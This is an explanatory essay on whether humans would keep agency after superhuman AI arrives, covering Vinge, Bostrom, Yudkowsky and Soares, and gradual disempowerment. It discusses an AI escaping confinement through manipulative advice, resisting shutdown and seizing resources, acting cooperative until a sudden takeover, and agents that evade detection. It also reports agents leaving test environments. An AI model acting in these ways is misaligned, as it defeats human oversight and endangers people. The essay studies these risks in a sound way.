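# Human agency after a technological singularity

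## What Vinge meant by the Singularity, and what keeping agency would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form. In the abstract of a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The second part of that prediction raises the question of human agency. Alongside such minds, ordinary people might die out, live under others' control, run their own affairs in some part of a larger civilisation, or still help decide where that civilisation goes. Any less advanced civilisation elsewhere in the galaxy would face the same possibilities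 if it had a neighbour with such minds.

### The idea before 1993

The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* and noted that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal technical progress, not superhuman minds.

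The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of such minds in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Today the usual term is superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

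Vinge complained that Good stopped his argument too early. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge first used the word in print in January 1983, in a piece for the magazine *Omni*. The doc.surf encyclopaedia entry *technological singularity* quotes his comparison of the coming transition with "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, as in mathematics, or where the rules change profoundly, as in physics. This does not require anything to become infinite, though the black hole comparison has misled people because a singularity in physics suggests a quantity going to infinity. The closest historical parallel he could offer was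 the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, which he thought a better match than the printing press, agriculture or fire.

### The 1993 paper

Vinge saw four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The link between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
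4. Biologists find means to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is an AI project in the ordinary sense. Vinge called work on interfaces and networks "intelligence amplification", and he thought it was very likely easier than AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in the human brain. The difference matters for agency because an amplified human, unlike a superhuman machine, starts out as a person.

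The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. In notes he wrote in 2003, included in a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still called the range reasonable. As of October 2026, about four years of that range remain.

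"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. People often take the Singularity to be a claim about speed, but Vinge expected great speed as a consequence of superhuman intelligence. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind running such trials much faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and that part of its progress would be creating more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale.

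Vinge left open how fast the change would come. In his 2003 notes, he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but would find it very hard to plan for a hard one. He was also not certain that either would happen. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities as if he were betting, with a very hard takeoff first and a world with no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complex software, second.

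### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge named two ways a mind can exceed a human one. One is weak superhumanity, in which a mind of human quality runs much faster. He introduced the term while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, and he imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. One day for the jailers would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner.

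Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of the mind. Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether even a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce a single human insight. He expected that it would not. A strongly superhuman mind would be to a human mind roughly what a human mind is to a dog's, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

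Uploading is a clear example of the weak kind of superintelligence. Uploading a person means copying the organisation of their brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. In 1998 Vinge noted that uploads who only ran faster would be superhuman to everyone outside the computer but would not become much greater in themselves, because even an immortal upload would stay within the limits of the original design. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence were implicitly based on this weak form, and that thinking about the strong form would produce the best guesses about the world after the Singularity.

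### Three claims in one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a critical discussion of Vinge's idea. According to his account in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the 13, and his comment is published with those of Brin and others.

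Bostrom found at least three separate claims in the word "singularity", which he called Verticality (technological development at some point becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence) and Unpredictability (beyond some point, people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear which of them were part of the definition. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity or Vinge would have been wrong about its nature. He considered this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

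The claims don't have to be true together. Bostrom considered a world with mature nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. He expected progress there to be very fast by present standards but saw no singularity, since people would still have to solve the huge design problems involved in complex machines. He and Vinge agreed that superintelligence might well be enough for a singularity even without nanotechnology. He had doubts about Unpredictability and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition.

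Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had also taken part in the 1998 discussion, later sorted the field in a similar way into schools of accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion. He added that the modest versions of the three support each other, while the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) through the arrival of superhuman AI and on to 2099 is making a precise forecast about a world that, under the strong event-horizon thesis, cannot be forecast. They also assume a pace of progress set by human engineers, but progress would be much faster in an intelligence explosion. Sandberg (2009) later counted nine meanings of the singularity in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, including the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

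Yudkowsky assigned Vinge to the event-horizon school and called its thesis the original meaning of "Singularity". Vinge's own 1998 summary is milder. He said that creating superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that such intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a much weaker claim than absolute unpredictability, although elsewhere Vinge did write of the "unknowable". Beyond these two points, he said, the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted".

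In one of the list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), an exasperated Hanson answered that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were left outside the concept and undefended. That is a fair complaint against a forecast. For the question of agency, though, such a minimal definition is useful because it does not include the end of the human era. Vinge believed that era would end, but he needed further arguments to reach that conclusion, and someone can accept both of his points and still reject it.

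The concept's boundaries are also unclear. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the same debate, argued that superhuman intelligence had already arrived in the form of large firms. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions draw on more prior thinking than any one person could hold in mind. If Sullivan is right, people have long lived with one kind of superhuman entity, though one made up of human beings.

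### Survival, self-government and steering

Whether people would "keep their agency" depends on how much agency is meant. The minimum is survival, which means only that a group continues to exist. With self-government, the group also decides its own affairs within some protected sphere. Steering is a greater degree of agency, in which the group has real influence on the direction of the whole civilisation.

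Gorillas have survival without self-government, because people decide whether their forests stand. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, made the comparison between gorillas and humans familiar as a warning. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes one primate as dominating the planet while the other is at the edge of annihilation. The Old Order Amish in the United States have self-government without steering. Their congregations decide which machines members may use and how members dress and worship, but they have almost no influence on the technology that the rest of the country develops. A civilisation confined to one planet might be in the same position if a far more advanced one had settled the stars around it and left it alone.

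Comfort is a poor guide to the level a group has reached. The best Vinge could hope for for people who stayed as they were was "benign treatment", perhaps including the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". They would be safe and well served, but if their mastery were only an appearance, their servants would be making the decisions and they would have only survival. They would have self-government only if their choices stood even when the stronger party preferred something else.

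At the other end, Vinge imagined a world in which minds of human ability persist as parts of larger minds, some of them doing only signal processing. Possibly none of them would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest things left to what people now call human. It is not clear that this should count as survival, let alone as keeping agency.

That case complicates the idea of "original" agency because the holder may change. In Vinge's most benign scenario, humans become their own successors by amplifying or otherwise altering themselves. If humanity is defined by descent, it would still be directing events, but unaltered humans (biological people who have not uploaded, merged with machines or radically enhanced themselves) might have no influence at all. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether humanity had kept its agency.

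Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. An immortal mind would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what sympathy the later being could have with its original self. If minds could also copy and merge parts of themselves, as he expected, it might become hard to say whose agency had continued.

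On what would become of people after a Singularity, or whether one would come at all, there are roughly six positions:

- Superhuman minds would displace humanity outright, by extinction or by reducing people to the standing that animals have now.
- Humans would lose influence gradually and without any attack, as competition pushed firms and states to hand one decision after another to machines.
- Humanity would continue in descendants who had altered themselves, and the future would belong to them.
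- Unaltered humans would keep a place of their own because the stronger minds wanted different territory, gained from trade or found it useful to uphold a common law.
- Humans would live under the protection of a benevolent superhuman guardian, or would deliberately keep the power to rule in their own hands.
- Growth in machine intelligence would run into limits before it ran away, so that no sudden break would take control out of human hands.

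## The case that superhuman minds would displace humanity outright

The arrival of greater-than-human minds would not by itself end the human era. People might refuse to build such minds, keep them locked up, or give them rules that they could not break. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, considered each of these ways out and rejected it. His argument comes down to four premises:

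1. If the technology is possible, competition will lead someone to build it, whatever governments decide.
2. Physical confinement of a superhuman machine will fail.
3. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, so rivals would build freer ones.
4. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

If all four are true, people will end up sharing the world with stronger minds that they cannot direct. This does not settle what those minds would do, and Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" on that question. Later writers have tried to replace the analogies with an argument.

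### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that banning thinking machines would only guarantee that someone else got them first.

In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge described an especially deadly form of this competition. Two states run military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, and each believes that the first to succeed wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big risks. Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event".

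Some experts today share the belief that drives his two states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first actor to build superintelligence could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. A government that believes this has good reason to hurry, and to fear any rival that is hurrying. Adherents of what the paper calls the extinction doctrine have much the same expectations about speed, but they think that humanity, including whichever state won the race, would probably lose control of the machine.

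Vinge's premise is strong against a ban by one country, which would let the others take the lead, but weaker against a ban that all the leading countries enforce on one another. To rule that out, Vinge would have to show that no such agreement could hold, and the only reason he gave was how much there was to gain from the technology. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed with him. So far this fits Vinge's picture of people who fear what they are building and build it anyway, but it could also be the start of a binding agreement.

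Even Vinge thought people could influence the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that because humans are the ones starting it, they have some freedom to choose the initial conditions. He admitted that it might not be clear which conditions to choose.

### Whether a machine could be held

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human status quo. But according to Vinge, Drexler argued that people could restrain such machines with rules or physical confinement, then examine and safely use their results.

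Vinge answered with the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and has only a limited data link to them. One second for them is eleven and a half days for him. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of his own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Five years of planning would take a little over two and a half minutes of outside time. Vinge guessed that a mind of this kind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years.

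Speed alone is not enough to free the prisoner, because it also lengthens his wait for each reply. By the same arithmetic, if a jailer takes an hour to read and answer a message, the prisoner waits 114 years. He has almost unlimited time to think but very little new information to think about. He may badly misjudge which advice his jailers would follow, and he can't run many experiments to find out.

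The weak point in Drexler's scheme is the machine's advice. A sealed machine whose advice nobody uses is safe, but nobody would pay to build it. Once people act on the advice, the machine influences the outside world. Checking the advice first helps only as long as the checkers can tell good advice from advice with a hidden purpose, and that becomes harder as the machine gets further ahead of them.

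A defender of Drexler could answer that Vinge's prisoner is a human being with a human wish to be free. A system built for one bounded task, such as checking a proof, need not want to escape, and its results may be easy to verify. This seems right for many tasks. Vinge could still reply that competition would favour whoever gave the machine wider tasks and looser checks, so his case against confinement depends heavily on his claim about competition.

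In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into the systems of outside organisations. The barriers developers build can therefore fail, even against agents much weaker than the confined superhuman mind Vinge imagined. These failures do not show that confinement is impossible in principle, because developers can repair a faulty barrier, and an agent that gets out during a test has not permanently escaped their control.

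### Rules and values

Drexler's other way to limit a machine was to build rules into its mind. Vinge compared these to the laws that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He called the idea a wonderful dream, in which a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. But he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than machines without them, so people competing with each other would choose the more dangerous kind.

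This argument assumes that safety holds a machine back from what it would otherwise do. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom described a different possibility, in which a superintelligence's creators can influence its values and, unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they intended. A machine that shares its makers' values does not need rules to hold it back, so a rival would gain nothing by leaving them out.

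Bostrom also denied that such a machine would later turn against its makers. He thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to "revolt" and adopt a worthier goal, because that would at most be a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He wrote that a superintelligence could spend its existence turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and that the only implausible part was that somebody would choose to build it.

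If Bostrom was right, the comparison with rabbits also fails, because rabbits had no say in what humans want. But under his argument, the people who choose a superintelligence's values are protected, and everyone else is protected only as far as those people care about them. A superintelligence that faithfully served a small group would leave most of humanity with no more control than Vinge expected.

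### From park benches to extinction

By 2012, the same observation about intelligence and goals had become part of the case for alarm. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out two theses about artificial agents. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, with some caveats. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as the bench-making machine wants benches.

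The thesis implies that a mind intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be good. Yudkowsky held something close to the opposite view in 1998, when he argued that superintelligent beings would be better than humans at working out the ultimate good and more likely to be motivated by it. He said his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, but added that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was not a matter of truth.

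Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful for almost any purpose. The bench-making machine can't make benches if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would make fewer benches if someone gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to protect its current one. It also has a reason to acquire more matter, energy and computing power, because it could then make more benches. People matter to the machine, even if it doesn't dislike them, because they can switch it off and because they use matter and energy that could go into benches. Most of these reasons would also apply to a machine whose goal was to prove theorems.

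This also strengthens Vinge's case against confinement. The prisoner he imagined wanted freedom as a person would, but a machine without that feeling could still have a reason to escape if it could better pursue its goals outside.

Neither thesis shows that a disaster is likely. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people will build. Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to seek power, but other considerations may outweigh it. A machine with a small task it can finish gains little from acquiring more resources. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether extra resources or continued operation is worth pursuing depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

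Arguing that displacement is likely, rather than just possible, requires an account of where a machine's goals come from. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. On this view, disaster does not require an unusually careless or malicious builder.

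Their reason concerns how developers make modern AI, which the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* discusses under the heading "Grown, Not Crafted". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and can in principle say what each line is for. AI developers instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a system to improve its performance in training. They choose what to reward, but they do not write the resulting motives and cannot identify them just by looking at the numbers.

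Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "you don't get what you train for," and illustrated the danger with the human taste for food. Evolution gave people a liking for sweet and fatty things, which led them to eat healthily in the ancestral environment. Once people could make Oreos and Doritos, what they enjoyed was often bad for them. Soares expects the same of AI, so a system that is helpful today probably won't stay helpful once it is much more capable.

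This is a direct answer to Bostrom's 1998 reply. Both sides can agree that a superintelligence would keep whatever final goals it had, but they disagree about whether its makers can give it the goals they intend. Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the usual method produces them.

The food example shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does. Evolution could not inspect a brain, test it in surroundings that did not yet exist, or go back and correct it. Developers can do all three to some extent. But they may also face a problem that evolution did not, which is a system that can tell when they are testing it and has reasons to look good. Soares's argument is strongest if a system's behaviour changes sharply when it gains new powers, because its good record beforehand is then weak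 evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Critics of the book have concentrated on gaps of this sort. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. The reviewer for Lawfare considered the thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question matters because developers may learn to correct bad goals if they have years of experience with systems only slightly less capable than the dangerous ones. They may fail to learn this if the change comes quickly or if the lessons stop applying at the higher level.

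The claim about control has also changed since 1993, when Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Amadori and colleagues describe the extinction doctrine's core thesis as the claim that humanity is not on track to develop ways of controlling superintelligence by the time it arrives. This thesis is about timing, so someone can accept it and still believe that control is possible and that a few more decades would be enough to achieve it.

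### Money and cooperation

A machine with the wrong goals would still need the means to act on them. In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More pointed out that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world drastically. It would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations, and physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first. More was mainly questioning how fast things would change, but his point also bears on control, because the people who run the mines, power stations and factories that a machine depends on can refuse to supply it.

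The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point. Vinge replied that he thought it plausible that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on those who stayed behind. This reply also applies to More.

How much this helps depends on how long "soon" is. A machine that destroyed its human suppliers too early would destroy itself, so the danger to human survival would be greatest after machines could maintain and replace their own equipment. Until then people would have leverage, but only if they noticed the problem and acted together. A machine could also need people's cooperation without being under their control. It could pay thousands of people to do separate jobs, and none of them would have to know or approve of the whole plan. It could also behave well while it was still dependent. Amadori and colleagues describe one scenario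 in which a system that had at first acted cooperatively suddenly takes over. More's objection therefore makes an immediate takeover less likely, but gives much less protection in an economy that machines already run.

### What would be left

Vinge wrote that if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, the result would be "pretty bad." He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility. He also cited Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that, given everything it could do, governments might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

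But Vinge suggested that extinction might not be the scariest outcome, and compared humanity's possible future to the ways humans treat animals. He found some of the cruder physical abuses implausible. However, he thought that some of the human-level minds working inside devices or larger minds might be very like people, except with a one-sided dedication to their task that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". These minds would be used for their abilities, while something else would have decided what they cared about.

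Vinge described the future differently in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies to the critics. He wrote that people who fear the post-human era reason from how humans treat animals, and that other comparisons might fit better. Bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so even the losers contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its knowledge can survive and few of its people die. He thought a world of superhuman minds that competed like this "need not be a cruel world" or one of extinction, though he admitted that it would still undermine the idea of a persistent self. The comparison with companies also doesn't show that unaltered humans would have a place in such a world, since others can use a bankrupt company's knowledge without giving the company any further say.

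A case that humanity would go extinct has to prove more than a case that it would lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places under very different conditions, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone predicting that everyone will die has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail and why no group would survive and recover. The bench-making machine offers one explanation, since a machine whose goal requires all the available matter has no reason to spare the last survivors. This assumes that the goal has no natural limit and that sparing the Earth would set that goal back more than the machine would accept.

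Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from irreversible civilisational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it. Disempowered people could still be alive and even prosperous. Disempowerment can also come about through gradual delegation, without any attack.

If everyone dies, as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts, none of the three levels of agency remains. If the machines leave some people alive, those people survive only until the machines have a better use for the space. They might seem to govern themselves if the machines ignored them, but the machines could overrule them at any time. On this view, people lose steering in every case, except perhaps those who become superhuman themselves.

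## The case that humans would lose influence gradually through competition

Some writers think people could lose control of civilisation without a machine ever acting against them, as one does in the scenarios of Vinge, Yudkowsky and Soares. Firms, governments and individuals would hand one task after another to machines that did it better or more cheaply, until human decisions had little effect on anything important. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this process its usual name.

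The argument is that humans could lose influence through competition without a sudden jump in what machines can do or any plan among the machines to seize power, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Learning how to give a machine the goals its makers intend, the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, would therefore not be enough to prevent this outcome.

### Why institutions have served people

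Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures provide much of what people want. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A ruler who lets the population starve loses taxpayers and soldiers, even if nobody can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

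In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. So firms mostly produce what people want to buy, and people can buy it mostly because employers need their work. Earlier machines did not break this link because each took over a narrow task, and people could move into other jobs. A machine that could do nearly all cognitive work could do those other jobs too. Income would then go to whoever owned or controlled the machines, and firms would have less reason to make what former workers wanted.

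Competition could reduce human influence even if no firm wants that result. A company whose managers review every decision will lose business to one whose AI systems decide immediately, if the systems' decisions are good enough. Companies can also copy an AI system, which requires only computing power, instead of spending years training a human expert. Expectations speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountancy has little reason to study it, so employers find fewer accountants and have more reason to buy AI systems.

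States have depended on people in more ways than firms have. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes, labour and soldiers pushed them to make institutions more responsive. States had reason to pay for schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check and could make revolt, the population's last resort, much harder.

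Culture is the least obvious area in which humans could lose influence. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This was a weak safeguard, and many murderous ideologies spread despite it. But if machines write, recommend and read most of what circulates, ideas can spread without benefiting their human audience.

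Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm has been slight, but Sydney seems to have lasted partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

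### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines' profits to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem of lost wages but create a political one. Governments need the taxes that wage earners pay, but if citizens lived on government payments instead, they would depend on a government that no longer needed anything from them.

They see the same difficulty elsewhere. If the state regulates AI-generated persuasion, it gains power over what citizens see and hear. If voters get more direct power over the state, anyone who can shape voters' opinions gains power too. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

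This shows that the remedies have drawbacks, but not that they must fail. A constitutional right to an income, enforced by independent courts, would be much harder to withdraw than a payment that a minister can cut. The more serious worry is enforcement. Constitutions have held partly because judges, officials and soldiers were willing to uphold them, and a state might automate those jobs.

### Prosperity without steering

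Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A simple example with illustrative figures shows how relative disempowerment could happen while everyone was getting richer.

Suppose people decide how 99% of a society's wealth is used and machines decide how the other 1% is used, regardless of who legally owns it. The wealth controlled by people grows by 5% a year, and the wealth controlled by machines grows by 30%. The two amounts are equal after *t* years, where 99 × 1.05^*t* = 1.30^*t*, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.05), or about 21.5 years.

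| Year | Human-directed wealth | Machine-directed wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 161 | 14 | 92% |
| 20 | 263 | 190 | 58% |
| 21.5 | 283 | 283 | 50% |
| 30 | 428 | 2,620 | 14% |
| 40 | 697 | 36,119 | 2% |

Human wealth has nearly tripled by the time people direct only half of the society's wealth, and after forty years it is seven times its starting level. Anyone looking only at living standards would see steady success. But by year forty, what the society builds, studies and settles would depend almost entirely on the 98% of its wealth that people do not direct. The change is also hard to see early on, since people still direct 92% of the wealth after ten years.

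Of the three levels of agency, people in this example keep survival and perhaps self-government but lose steering. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

Relative loss can also turn into absolute loss, because some goods are in fixed supply. If the price of land rose in step with the society's total wealth, people in year 40 could afford only about a fiftieth as much land as at the start, despite being seven times richer. They might have excellent medicine and entertainment but be unable to pay for somewhere to live. Kulveit and colleagues also expect machines to compete with people for energy and raw materials.

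A low share of wealth does not by itself prove that people have permanently lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate to a machine may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the machine, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, people who directed 14% of the wealth would still be in control if they could reclaim the rest by a vote.

### The evolutionary version

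Kulveit and colleagues explain the loss of influence through particular institutions. An older and more general argument relies only on competition and copying. In a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asked what would happen if minds that could copy themselves competed freely for a long time. People spend much of their lives on humour, art, play and friendship. These may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, but a mind that only worked might leave more copies of itself than one that took time off to enjoy things.

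Bostrom also imagined minds that replaced parts of themselves with more efficient standard components, until nobody was conscious any more. Such a society, which he later called a "Disneyland with no children", could be rich and technologically advanced without containing anyone who benefited from it.

Competition can eliminate a trait even if its disadvantage is small. If a population that values leisure grows 1% a year more slowly than its rivals, its size relative to theirs halves about every 70 years. It may keep growing in absolute numbers, as human wealth does in the example above, but it may start to shrink if resources run out and its rivals can take its share.

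Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied this reasoning to AI. He used three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions involves genes, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on Chrome's technology. AI agents would meet all three conditions, since companies build many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well. They could also change much faster than animals, because a new generation might take minutes.

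Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish agents, by which he means agents that behave in ways that spread their own design, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, the rival's agent has all the same options and can also commit a crime when that would give it an advantage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a less obvious case, in which an AI helps people build systems that are more intelligent but also harder for humans to interpret. Its users get what they wanted, but people lose some of their ability to check the next generation.

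The weak point in this argument is that people may do the selecting. They have bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, and buyers of AI could choose obedient systems in the same way. Hendrycks accepts that being useful would help a system spread, but adds that merely appearing useful would help too, so much depends on how well buyers can tell the difference. He also expects companies to stop checking their systems after months or years without a mistake, because checking costs money.

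Even if buyers could tell the difference, they would choose what suited themselves. A firm might be happy with an agent that broke the law and was never caught. Good choices by buyers would therefore protect the buyers much better than they protected everyone else, and would protect nobody once machines were deciding which machines to copy.

### What evidence there is

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources, as existing examples of governments that need their people less. A government that does not depend on taxes has less reason to listen to taxpayers, who in turn take less part in politics. The government can use the resource income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Several Gulf monarchies fit this pattern, giving citizens generous benefits but little say in government.

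Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an illustration and do not test the link. Some of them were autocracies before they found oil, so oil cannot be the whole explanation. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues, which suggests that a country with strong institutions can take in such income without losing them.

The comparison may understate the danger in one respect, though, because oil replaces a state's need for taxes but not its need for human soldiers, police and officials. A state that automated these jobs as well would depend on its citizens far less than any government does today, and Norway's experience is little evidence of how that would turn out.

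Another historical comparison is Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which Kulveit and colleagues cite. The aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position, and owning the old kind of wealth did not give them control of the new kind. The example challenges what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over many or even most human tasks without ending the economy as people know it. Even those who expect the most automation think people will still take part as owners of capital and as consumers. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, in a country whose laws still protected their property, so the example is better evidence about whether humans would keep control than about whether they would survive.

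The stable labour share shows that a century of mechanisation did not cut workers out of the American economy. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that none of those machines could replace human thought in general, but then past data can't confirm their prediction either. They suggest that researchers measure AI's share of the economy separately and count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

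The available forecasts rest on personal judgement or on theory. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of institutions that respond to whatever crisis is most visible. In the model, they keep moving money and experts away from long-term work and hand more decisions to AI, and human officials lose the skills they would need to take those decisions back.

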